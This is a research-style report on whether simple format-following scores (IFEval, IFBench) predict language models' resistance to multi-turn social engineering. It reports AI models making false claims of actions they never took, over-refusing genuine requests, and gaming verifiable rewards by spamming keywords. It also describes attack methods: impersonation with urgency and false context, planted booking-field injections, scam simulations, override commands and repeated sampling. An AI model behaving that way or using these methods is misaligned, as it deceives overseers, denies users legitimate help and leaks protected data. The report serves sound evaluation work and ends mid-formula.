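# Do simple rule-following tests predict whether a language model resists social engineering?

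## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models as customer service agents, tutors and office assistants, and give each one rules to follow. Some rules govern the form of an answer, such as a word limit or a file format, and a short script can check whether the model followed them. Other rules protect something, such as a password or a customer's address. People sometimes try to get the model to break these rules through social engineering, for example by giving a false identity, imposing a deadline or inventing an emergency. Researchers routinely test models on the rules a script can check, but it is unclear whether a high score on those tests predicts how well a model resists social engineering.

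A hotel's booking assistant, for example, might have two rules in its system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages. The rules are "answer in valid JSON of at most 50 words" and "never give out a booking's access code". JSON is a standard format that stores data as labelled fields that other software can read. The access code opens the door of the room, and each booking record the assistant looks up includes the code.

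A model's simple rule-following score is the share of plain rules, such as format constraints, that it satisfies when nobody is trying to make it break them. A format constraint is a rule about the form of an answer that a script can check. For example, a hotel's assistant may have to reply in JSON and stay within a word limit. When a customer asks when check-in starts and whether the hotel has parking, the assistant returns a JSON object with two fields and about ten words. A script parses the object, counts the words and records a pass.

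A caller then sends five messages. In the first he asks a routine question about a booking. In the second he says he is the duty manager, in the third he says a guest is locked out in the rain and he has no time, and in the fourth he says head office has already cleared the request. He asks for the code only in the fifth. His claims are all false, but each of the first four messages would pass for normal hotel business. This is layered manipulation, which means combining several pressures or building them up over several messages.

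The question is whether, across models, how well a model keeps the format rule with the ordinary customer predicts whether it keeps the access-code rule with the caller.

An assistant can follow one of the two rules and break the other in the same answer. It might give the caller the code in a correctly formatted twelve-word JSON object, which the script would record as another pass. It might also refuse him in a friendly paragraph of prose, which breaks the format rule but protects the guest. An assistant that refuses everyone, including the customer who asked about parking, never leaks a code but is useless. Because of this fault, called over-refusal, resistance has to mean keeping the rules under manipulation while still doing legitimate work.

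### How a model receives its instructions

A raw language model continues whatever text it gets, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers change this with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests paired with good responses. The model then tends to do what the user asks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with their training habits, attributes recent gains in instruction following to instruction tuning.

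The examples are usually conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the person typing. Tool messages contain the output of programs, such as a web search or a database lookup, and assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies. In the hotel example, the hotel's two rules are in a developer message, the caller's story is in user messages, and the booking record is in a tool message.

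Other companies use different labels. According to the comparison in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), Anthropic and Google each offer a single place for system instructions, and Anthropic's interface puts tool results in marked blocks inside user messages. Here, "system prompt" means the hotel's text under any of these labels.

The application sets each message's role, and the person typing cannot change it. If they claim to be the manager or type something that looks like a system message, their text still arrives as a user message. But role labels are only special markers in one long stream of text, and they help only if training has taught the model to treat text differently according to its label. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models of the time often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the system prompt. They compared this to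 an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights.

Their remedy was the instruction hierarchy, a policy for which instruction the model should follow when sources conflict. In OpenAI's current version, the order from highest to lowest authority is system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI gives text in tool messages no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some.

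Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the policy as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

In the hotel example, the system prompt restricts B₀ to short JSON answers that do not contain the code. If the customer asks for a reply in Spanish, the model should honour the request, because it can write a short JSON answer in Spanish without the code. When the caller asks for the code, the intersection is empty because no response can both contain the code and leave it out, so the model should disregard his request.

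This procedure gives the same result whether or not the caller is telling the truth. A real duty manager who wrote in through the customer chat should also be refused, because the hotel wrote "never" and he is writing as a user. If the hotel had written "give the code only to staff", the model would have to weigh the evidence that he was staff, because the hierarchy alone would not settle the case.

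*IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test built around conflicts between sources, distinguishes instruction following (whether a model satisfies a given instruction) from instruction hierarchy (which instruction prevails). The ordinary customer tests only instruction following, since nothing he asks for conflicts with the system prompt. The caller tests source discrimination, which is telling an instruction that has authority from one that only claims it. Content alone does not always reveal the difference. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) states that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. One email that the model reads may only provide information, while another implies a request to share those details.

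A model can also break a rule under pressure simply because the rule is too complicated for it to follow. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) points out that this kind of failure can be mistaken for a failure of instruction hierarchy. For example, a model that cannot count to 50 will break a 50-word limit no matter who it is talking to.

The *Model Spec* covers a case close to the caller's. According to OpenAI, lower-ranking text should not change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether that text gives an order, makes a moral appeal or argues about what the rule really means. This is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not fully meet it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in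 new situations. This applies directly to the hotel, because the caller's messages do not look like a crude attack, and a model might have learned to refuse requests that do without learning to check where a request comes from.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and social engineering

Social engineering is a method of attack in which the attacker gets a target to break its rules by manipulating its trust or judgement. The term comes from attacks on people.

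Prompt injection is an attack delivered through instructions planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In the hotel, a guest could fill the "special requests" field of a booking with an instruction to reveal codes, and the assistant would read it when it looked up the booking. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the subversive instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. This report uses the narrower sense, so the caller's attack does not count as prompt injection.

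A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model give content or help that its rules forbid, usually safety rules that a developer trained into it. Jailbreaks therefore often conflict with no earlier instruction in the conversation, as Wallace and colleagues note. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) still places them in the hierarchy, as user instructions meant to override a system-level instruction to be safe. The hotel's caller is at best a marginal case, because a door code is not dangerous in the way that instructions for a weapon are, and it is off limits only because of one line in the system prompt. The most similar case in the research literature is an example from Guo and colleagues, in which a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it.

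These categories overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Outside researchers reported one such email to the company in 2025. It was written as ordinary office correspondence and worked in half of the attempts in testing. The company likens an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and whom outsiders constantly try to mislead. In 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025), though The Decoder called the comparison with scams and social engineering misleading.

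Whoever is right about the analogy, prompt injection and social engineering have to be distinguished when interpreting the evidence. A bare command hidden in a web page is only prompt injection, while the caller uses only social engineering. A model could resist one and not the other, so a result on planted commands is only partial evidence of how the model would respond to the caller.

Attacks similar to the caller's have already happened. In the first half of 2026, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to attach new email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, then reset the passwords. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), they had to use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to match the account owner's location, and then seem simply to have asked the chatbot for the change. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta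 AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, relaying the New York Times, reported that roughly 20,000 accounts were compromised. Reports disagree on whether two-factor authentication, a second login check, protected people. Engadget wrote that it did not, while Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) said the affected accounts did not have it. Meta reportedly blamed the verification systems around the model, not the model itself. If that is correct, the case shows how much damage a misled assistant can do once it has access to accounts, but it is weak evidence about how well the model resists manipulation.

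### Why a cheap test would be worth having

Testing whether a model follows format constraints takes little work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes IFEval, a widely used test of this kind, as having about 500 prompts, each with one to three instructions drawn from 25 types. A script grades every answer, and anyone can rerun the test on a new model.

Testing the access-code rule takes more work, mainly because somebody has to invent the caller's story, watch how the model responds, change the approach and try again. This has to be done many times, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Grading is less of a problem because a script can search an answer for the code, although it can miss a code leaked in pieces or as a hint. Guo and colleagues automated part of the caller's work with a second model that proposes a message, tries it on the model under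 test and revises it based on the result, within a fixed number of attempts. They still left jailbreaks out of their training tasks, because no script can grade those objectively and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

If the simple rule-following score predicted resistance to social engineering, the hotel could run the test on a dozen models and choose the one with the highest score. If it does not, the hotel may choose a model that formats JSON best but leaks codes, and the score would not reveal the problem beforehand.

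### Two claims that people run together

The claim that rule-following carries over to social engineering resistance can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean skill transfer, where improving a model's rule-following also improves its resistance. It can also mean prediction across models, where we use data from other models to estimate a model's resistance score from its rule-following score.

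Suppose three developers give their models extra practice on format constraints. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Format score, before | Resistance, before | Format score, after | Resistance, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 75 | 98 | 80 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 88 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 78 | 80 |

Practice on format raised resistance by five points in every model, so the skill transferred. But the format score doesn't help to choose between the models, because its correlation with resistance is zero both before and after the training. A and C are 20 points apart on format but equally resistant. B scores between them on format but is the easiest to manipulate, so something other than its skill with JSON explains its low resistance.

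Conversely, format scores could predict resistance across models even if practice with JSON made no model more resistant, because both could have a common cause. Restaurants with no spelling mistakes on the menu may tend to have clean kitchens, because the same careful owner looks after both. An inspector could then learn something about the kitchen from the menu, but correcting the spelling would not clean the kitchen. Similarly, a developer with money and patience might produce models that are both good at format and hard to manipulate.

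Some published results support one of the two claims but not the other. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on simple rules that a Python script could check, many of them format constraints. In most of the tasks, an automated attacker tried to get the model to break the rule. The model's robustness against human attackers who adapted their approach as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is good evidence of skill transfer, although the model practised under attack and not with ordinary customers. It doesn't help compare GPT-5-Mini with a model from another company. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also tests skill transfer. It builds training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and measures whether the gains reach tests from outside the training set.

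*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) compared leading models on question-answering tasks with planted instructions. It found that larger models, and models better at following instructions, were not necessarily more robust. This does not settle whether rule-following tests predict resistance to social engineering, because the models are old and a planted instruction is very different from a caller who tells a story over five messages. But the finding does not contradict the GPT-5-Mini result.

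A developer deciding what to train on needs to know about skill transfer. The hotel only chooses between finished models, so it needs to know about prediction across models. That prediction also has to hold between model families, which are groups of models that come from one developer and share a lineage, such as Llama, Qwen, GPT, Claude or Gemini. A score could rank the models within one family correctly and still fail between families, where the training differs most.

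## What a simple rule-following test measures

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built the format test IFEval, described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a language model acting as grader can be wrong, so IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can check. It includes "Write 450 to 500 words" but excludes "Write with a funny tone", because readers may disagree about what is funny.

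To make each of the 541 prompts, the team attached randomly chosen instructions to an ordinary task such as writing an essay. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, which they removed, and to reword the rest. They then checked every prompt by hand. One prompt combines a question about who built the first artificial ice rink with an instruction to answer in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer passes with a name, a place and a year in about a dozen words. The script counts the words but does not check whether the name is right.

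### Grading one answer by hand

Suppose a hotel guest asks an assistant when rooms are ready and whether there is parking. He adds three rules: use no commas, write at most 20 words, and end with the exact phrase "See you soon." The assistant replies in two lines. The first is "Of course, happy to help:" and the second is "Rooms are ready from 3 pm. Parking is free. See you soon." It puts the last sentence in bold, so the raw text has two asterisks on each side of that sentence.

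Strict grading checks the raw text of the answer. Loose grading checks eight versions of it, including the unedited original, made by applying every combination of three edits: deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. The answer passes a rule under loose grading if at least one version passes it under strict grading.

| Rule | Strict | Loose | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
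| No commas | fail | pass | The only comma is in the first line |
| At most 20 words | pass | pass | The answer has 17 words |
| End with the phrase | fail | pass | Two asterisks come after the phrase |

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all rules that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every rule. Now add a second guest, who wants his reply in capital letters only and gets ordinary sentences, which no edit can rescue. Over the two prompts and four rules, the assistant scores:

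- prompt-level strict: 0 of 2, or 0%
- instruction-level strict: 1 of 4, or 25%
- prompt-level loose: 1 of 2, or 50%
- instruction-level loose: 3 of 4, or 75%

The spread is smaller on the full test. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, the same answers scored from 76.9% (prompt-level strict) to 85.4% (instruction-level loose). Later papers differ in which score they report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only prompt-level strict accuracy, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) averages all four. *Jais 2* (2026) adds a rule that an answer gets zero if it is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

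The right score for the hotel depends on who reads the answer. If booking software has to parse a JSON object, a greeting in front of the object breaks the software, so the hotel needs strict accuracy. A guest would not mind the greeting. Loose grading can also pass answers that broke the rule. If the guest had set a limit of 15 words, the 17-word reply would have broken it but passed loose grading, because only 12 words remain once the first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues warn about this and use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

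### How close models are to the top

IFEval no longer separates the strongest models well. *OpenCompass* (2026), a platform that runs many tests, lists GPT-5 at 94.6% on IFEval and GPT-4.1 at 88.2%, with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several Chinese models in between. Its scores are much further apart on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, where GPT-4.1 gets 6.0% and Gemini 3 Pro gets 38.0%.

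Small models do about as well as large ones. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 95.0% for a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Alibaba Cloud reports 92.6% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The 2.4-point difference is about 13 of the 541 prompts, if both figures are prompt-level. A model may also lose points because a prompt is faulty. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original test and corrected them before running their own tests.

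A hotel choosing between leading models would therefore learn very little from IFEval, and scores this close together can hardly predict anything else. But a model that scores 95% has not necessarily mastered plain rules, because models score lower on harder tests of the same kind.

### New rules, and old rules in new words

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 instruction types. For a new test, IFBench, they wrote 58 new types and attached them to 300 real user requests that they had kept out of public datasets. One new type requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Scripts still graded the responses. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

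The team's own training runs support the suspicion that part of an IFEval score reflects practice on the test's own rules. Training on IFEval's 25 types of rule raised a model's IFEval score directly, but its IFBench score depended much less on how many of those types it had practised. The numbers in a rule also mattered. A model that practised with limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model that had practised on the tested range.

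Models have improved on IFBench since then, but they remain much further apart than on IFEval. These are Alibaba Cloud's figures, from the launch of its own Qwen3.5:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 |

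The six models score within 4 points of each other on IFEval but are spread over 18.5 points on IFBench. Qwen3.5 ranks fifth on IFEval and first on IFBench. These scores come from a company's launch table, so they deserve some suspicion, but independent tests also gave Claude low scores on IFBench. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that built IFBench, published results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation. Three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% and Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Grok 4.3 now has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, at 83.3%.

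According to Ai2, the scores cluster by model family and do not follow the ranking by general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the top models on Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time. A staff member there said that developers train hard on coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves precise instruction following. His comment appeared on the blog of the test's maker, but *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* reports a similar result. Its methods for selecting better training examples improved knowledge and answer quality but not IFEval scores.

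Dong and colleagues generated nine variants, or "cousins", of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three say the same thing in other words, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change a detail, such as 450 words instead of 400. Under their measure, reliable@10, a model passes a case only if it passes the original and all nine cousins. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure. The weakest open model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

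Some of that fall comes from requiring ten passes in a row. A model that passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all ten only about 66% of the time (0.959 to the tenth power). GPT-5 did better than that, which suggests that its failures are concentrated in certain tasks and that it handles the rest fairly reliably. The measure also changes how the models rank. Gemma-3-IT-27B is 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10.

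*Inverse IFEval* uses instructions that demand the opposite of what human annotators reward when they write training examples, such as tidy formatting, commented code and correct answers. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, fall into eight types, including code without comments, deliberately wrong answers and advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks. A script cannot grade most of the answers, so language models grade them, and they matched human experts 98% of the time. The best of the mid-2025 models, OpenAI's o3, scored about 76% in both languages. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, ranked 5th on IFEval but 13th or 15th on Inverse IFEval (the paper gives both). Some of a high IFEval score evidently comes from models doing what they were trained to do anyway.

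Other tests spread the rules over a conversation. Multi-IF extends IFEval to several turns and languages. Alibaba Cloud reports scores of 57.9 for GPT-5.2 and 64.2 for Gemini 3 Pro on MultiChallenge, another multi-turn test. IFBench also has a multi-turn version, in which the user first gets an ordinary answer and then asks for a rewrite that obeys a rule. The multi-turn version isn't necessarily harder. After training on single-turn rules, one small Qwen model scored 45.9% on the single-turn version and 71.7% on the multi-turn one. The earlier turns in IFBench only supply a draft, whereas the hotel's caller uses them to build trust.

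### Which kinds of rule the tests cover

A hotel's rules fall into five kinds, and IFEval's 25 instruction types can be sorted into the same five, although some of the hotel's rules look different from IFEval's. The count in each row is approximate because a few instruction types could go in either of two rows.

| Kind of rule | Hotel example | IFEval types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the answer | Reply in JSON of at most 50 words | 16 |
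| Required content | Always mention the check-in time | 7 |
| Prohibition | Never mention rival hotels | 2 |
| Secrecy | Never give out an access code | 0 |
| Who may change a rule | Only the hotel may lift the ban on codes | 0 |

IFEval has two prohibitions, a list of forbidden words and a ban on commas. IFBench mostly adds rules about counting, copying and formatting, which belong in the top two rows of the table. *Inverse IFEval* adds prohibitions that are hard for a model to obey because they go against its habits, such as a ban on bullet points. None of these tests has a rule about keeping secrets.

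A script can search for a leaked code just as IFEval's checker searches for forbidden words. But an IFEval user who forbids a word does not want to see it, while the caller wants the code, which the assistant has in the booking record. RuLES and System IFEval also grade with a script, but the situations they test differ from IFEval's.

Unlike the other rules, the one in the last row can't be tested with a single answer. Someone without authority has to try to lift the ban, and so does someone with authority, because an assistant that refuses both may refuse everything.

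### What the tests leave out

IFEval gives every model the same 541 prompts, none of which were designed to make a model fail.

A simple rule-following test also has no conflict between sources, by design. Zhou and colleagues removed prompts whose instructions contradicted one another. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand for cases where a model could satisfy the question or the rule but not both. Dong and colleagues left the system prompt empty unless the model came with a default one. In the notation of the instruction hierarchy, there is usually only one set of instructions, and the intersection is never empty. A model could therefore score 100% while ignoring the difference between a system prompt and a user message.

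The test also has no stakes, since a stray comma harms nobody and the model gains nothing by including one. The format score could therefore mislead the hotel in either direction. A developer may have trained the model to guard passwords far more carefully than it avoids commas, in which case the score understates how well it would keep the code. Or the assistant may follow trivial rules because it has no reason to violate them, but break the rule about codes when a guest seems to be standing in the rain.

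Perhaps the most important omission is a conflict between whoever wrote the rule and whoever the model is talking to. In IFEval the user is both, so obeying the rule also pleases the user. In the hotel example, the hotel wrote the rule but the assistant is talking to the caller, and it has to disappoint him to keep the rule. *Inverse IFEval* also lacks this conflict. A user who asks for a wrong answer is entitled to one, so the model still does well by doing what the user says.

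### Hard cases for the definition

The simple rule-following score depends only on the text that comes out, and some models fit its definition awkwardly.

A model can understand a rule and still break it by miscounting. Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with word limits and varied the number in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B failed many cases when the limit changed from "at most 600" to "at most 610". It is hard to believe the model was willing to respect one limit but not the other. Before Pyatkin and colleagues trained it further, a version of Tülu 3 followed 94.2% of IFEval's formatting rules, 68.6% of its length rules and 7.0% of IFBench's rules about individual words. The definition rightly counts these as failures, since the hotel's software will reject a 53-word answer whatever the cause. But they are counting errors, and a model doesn't need to count to keep a door code secret. The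 hotel would learn more from scores for each type of rule than from the total.

A format test does not reliably penalise or reward unnecessary refusals. Suppose the assistant answers the guest who asked about parking with "I can't help with that." The reply has no commas and is under 20 words, but it lacks the closing phrase, so it passes 2 of 3 rules under strict grading. The helpful answer, with its greeting and bold type, passed only 1 of 3. Under other rules, such as a minimum length, the refusal would do badly. A low score can therefore come from a model that is cautious, clumsy or both.

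A model can also have the opposite fault, following the rules without doing the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with rewards for satisfying verifiable rules. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In their most extreme example, a model asked to solve a problem about flower prices and include certain keywords wrote the keywords in bold over and over instead of solving the problem. When the team added a reward for answering the question, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1, so IFEval alone would rank the less useful model six points higher.

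## What resistance to manipulation is and how it is measured

A model's defensive posture is the kind of response it tends to give under pressure. Suppose the hotel gives its booking assistant a tool for messaging the front desk. When the caller asks for the access code in his fifth message, the assistant might give it to him. It might refuse him, but also refuse most other requests, including the one about parking. It might withhold the code but still tell him when check-in starts. Or it might withhold the code, warn the front desk that someone may be impersonating the duty manager, and keep serving guests.

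The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model breaks the rule under test. Lower is better, but the rate does not distinguish between the ways a model can respond without breaking the rule, so a model that over-refuses can still score a perfect 0%.

### Why refusals need their own score

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these behaviours in the same models. Each model acted as a personal assistant with access to its owner's simulated messages, bank accounts and passwords. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who wrote to the assistant under a false identity, such as the owner's mother, and made a planned series of escalating requests. The system prompt told the assistant to verify suspicious requests independently and never to share sensitive information with unverified people, so an assistant that gave in usually broke an explicit rule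 as well. An attack counted as successful if the log showed an unauthorised payment or a leaked credential.

The team also had genuine contacts make 40 reasonable requests in each language. These are some of the results in Chinese, in percent:

| Model | Attack success | Genuine requests completed | Completed after checking | Genuine requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 45.0 |
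| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 62.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 with extra security rules | 36.9 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi 2.5 and GLM-5 with extra security rules have almost the same attack success rate but handle genuine requests very differently. Claude refused more than a third of the genuine requests. Kimi completed nearly all of them and checked none. GLM-5 checked most of them and then did what the contact asked.

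GPT-5.4 has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it completed only 11 of the 40 genuine requests (27.5%) and explicitly refused 18. Much of its apparent resistance is probably over-refusal. In English, it completed more genuine requests (47.5%), but more attacks also succeeded (43.1%).

Checking a story does not guarantee safety either. Among models without extra rules or training, DeepSeek-v4 verified the largest share of the attackers' claims (31.6%) but still fell for 75.0% of the attacks in Chinese. In one English conversation, it contacted all five available people and then sent $6,550, because the attacker's accomplices had answered every enquiry.

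A model can also claim to have done something it never did. The hotel's assistant might tell the caller "I've alerted the front desk" without sending a message, which leaves the hotel unaware of the attempt. He and colleagues counted such false claims by comparing what each assistant said with its log. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 over 160 Chinese attack tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. The team argues that much of Claude's apparent safety comes from these claims, but the counts alone do not establish that, because Seed 2.0 made 227 and gave in far more often. Even so, anyone testing the hotel's assistant should check that the warning reached the front desk's inbox.

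Adding security rules to the system prompt did not reliably fix this. With five added rules, GLM-5's attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 36.9%, but its false claims rose from 187 to 221. The same rules cut GPT-5.4's attack success rate from 18.1% to 0.6% and slightly reduced its false claims, but its refusals of genuine requests rose from 45% to 55%.

### Pressures and how they combine

The caller's five messages combine authority (the duty manager), urgency (the guest in the rain), false context (head office's clearance) and gradual build-up. He could also use reciprocity by doing the assistant a small favour, such as correcting a booking error, and then asking for one in return.

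In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how such pressures combine in 18,648 simulated conversations in English and Chinese. One model played a scammer and one played an ordinary person, such as an online shopper asking about an order. The ten scenarios came from fraud types described by China's Ministry of Public Security, including fake investments, romance scams and impersonation of police officers. Each of eight models played both roles against every model, including itself. A conversation ended when the target fell for the scam or recognised it, when it reached ten turns, or when the exchange broke down. The scammer model reported the outcome, and two human annotators checked it against the conversation.

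Most scams combined several tactics. About 84% of the English conversations involved false credentials, 84% an attempt to move the target to a private channel, and 78% urgency. Urgency appeared in only 51% of the Chinese conversations. These shares are approximate because the researchers used software to group the conversations into topics and then assigned tactics to whole topics.

The scammers succeeded in 4.1% of Chinese conversations and 5.4% of English ones. Results varied by target:

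| Model playing the target | Scam succeeded, Chinese / English (%) | Target recognised the scam, Chinese / English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 / 1.5 | 69.3 / 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 / 0.8 | 45.4 / 30.0 |
| SparkDesk 3.5 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 38.7 / 24.7 |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 32.1 / 35.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.6 / 8.3 | 42.6 / 22.7 |
| Grok 4 | 4.2 / 4.2 | 33.9 / 43.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 8.7 / 16.5 | 25.6 / 22.6 |
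| Llama 3.1-405B | 11.6 / 8.0 | 15.5 / 20.3 |

A target could avoid the scam without recognising it. DeepSeek-R1 was the hardest to deceive in English, but it identified the scam in only 30% of conversations. Another 43% ran out of turns without a clear outcome. The rest ended in errors, mostly because a model's safety training stopped the role-play.

The targets mostly defended themselves by slowing the scammer down. They resisted moving to a private channel (95% of Chinese conversations and 71% of English ones), questioned credentials (78% and 74%), asked for independent proof of identity (48% and 53%) and delayed decisions (38% and 54%). They hardly ever considered walking away. Their defences often matched the pressure, as they delayed in response to urgency and sought verification in response to claimed authority.

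Yuan and colleagues warn against reading these results as a security ranking. They left out the GPT models, which refused to write any scam messages, but that refusal does not show how well those models would resist scams as targets. The simulation also differs from the hotel case, since the target played a person protecting their own money, not an assistant following its employer's rule. The study counted a target as having fallen for the scam if it agreed in words to pay. It included no honest callers, so it could not measure over-refusal.

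In Chinese, success rates varied nearly as much between scammers as between targets, from 0.3% with Qwen-Max as the scammer to 10.1% with DeepSeek-R1. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the attacker and the defender, and a model may look resistant because its attacker was weak. He and colleagues similarly found that, against the small model Qwen3-8B, attack plans written by people succeeded 84.3% of the time, while the best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time.

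### Why jailbreak and injection results are not enough

Most published success rates come from jailbreaks or prompt injection. In a typical single-message jailbreak, a tester disguises a request that the model would normally refuse, sends it and grades the answer. The attacker does not build trust over several messages, and the model has not been given anyone's secret to protect. A model could learn to recognise the disguise and still fail to resist the hotel's caller, whose messages all look normal.

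The names studies give to attacks can also be misleading. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests customer-service models in ten common scenarios, such as refunds and account recovery, using 100 scripts based on practical manipulation tactics. It calls these attacks "direct prompt injection", although its setting is close to the hotel's. Because the scripts are standard, every model faces the same attacks, but the test doesn't cover a caller who changes their story after a refusal, as the hotel's caller can.

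He and colleagues repeated their attacks with blunt commands added to the attacker's messages, such as an order to ignore the safety rules. The attack success rate in Chinese rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. The team suggests that Claude detected the commands and responded more cautiously. A model chosen for its resistance to one kind of attack could therefore be far less resistant to the other.

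The team's figures do not support its strong conclusion that resisting social engineering and resisting injected commands are independent abilities. The eleven models' rankings under the two conditions have a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This correlation does not prove that the abilities are related either, because the second set of attacks still contained all the social engineering of the first. To separate the two abilities, the team would have needed to test the injected commands alone.

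### What happens over many attempts

Let p be the chance that the caller gets the code in one conversation. He fails with probability 1 − p. If his attempts are independent and equally likely to work, he fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a p = 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 5% after 10 attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. An assistant that resists 99.5% of attempts may therefore not be safe in a public chat window that anyone can reopen.

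A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply when asked again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their graders found a harmful answer. They then collected 100 answers to each request at an ordinary setting for randomness. An automated grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%.

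The formula can still give the wrong answer, because real attempts are rarely independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose one story in 200 always works on the hotel's assistant and the other 199 never do. A caller who picks a story at random has a 0.5% chance of success. His chance is still 0.5% if he tells that same story 100 times, but it rises to 39% if he picks a story at random each time.

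Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for such differences by giving each harmful request its own p. They assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts k, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then roughly:

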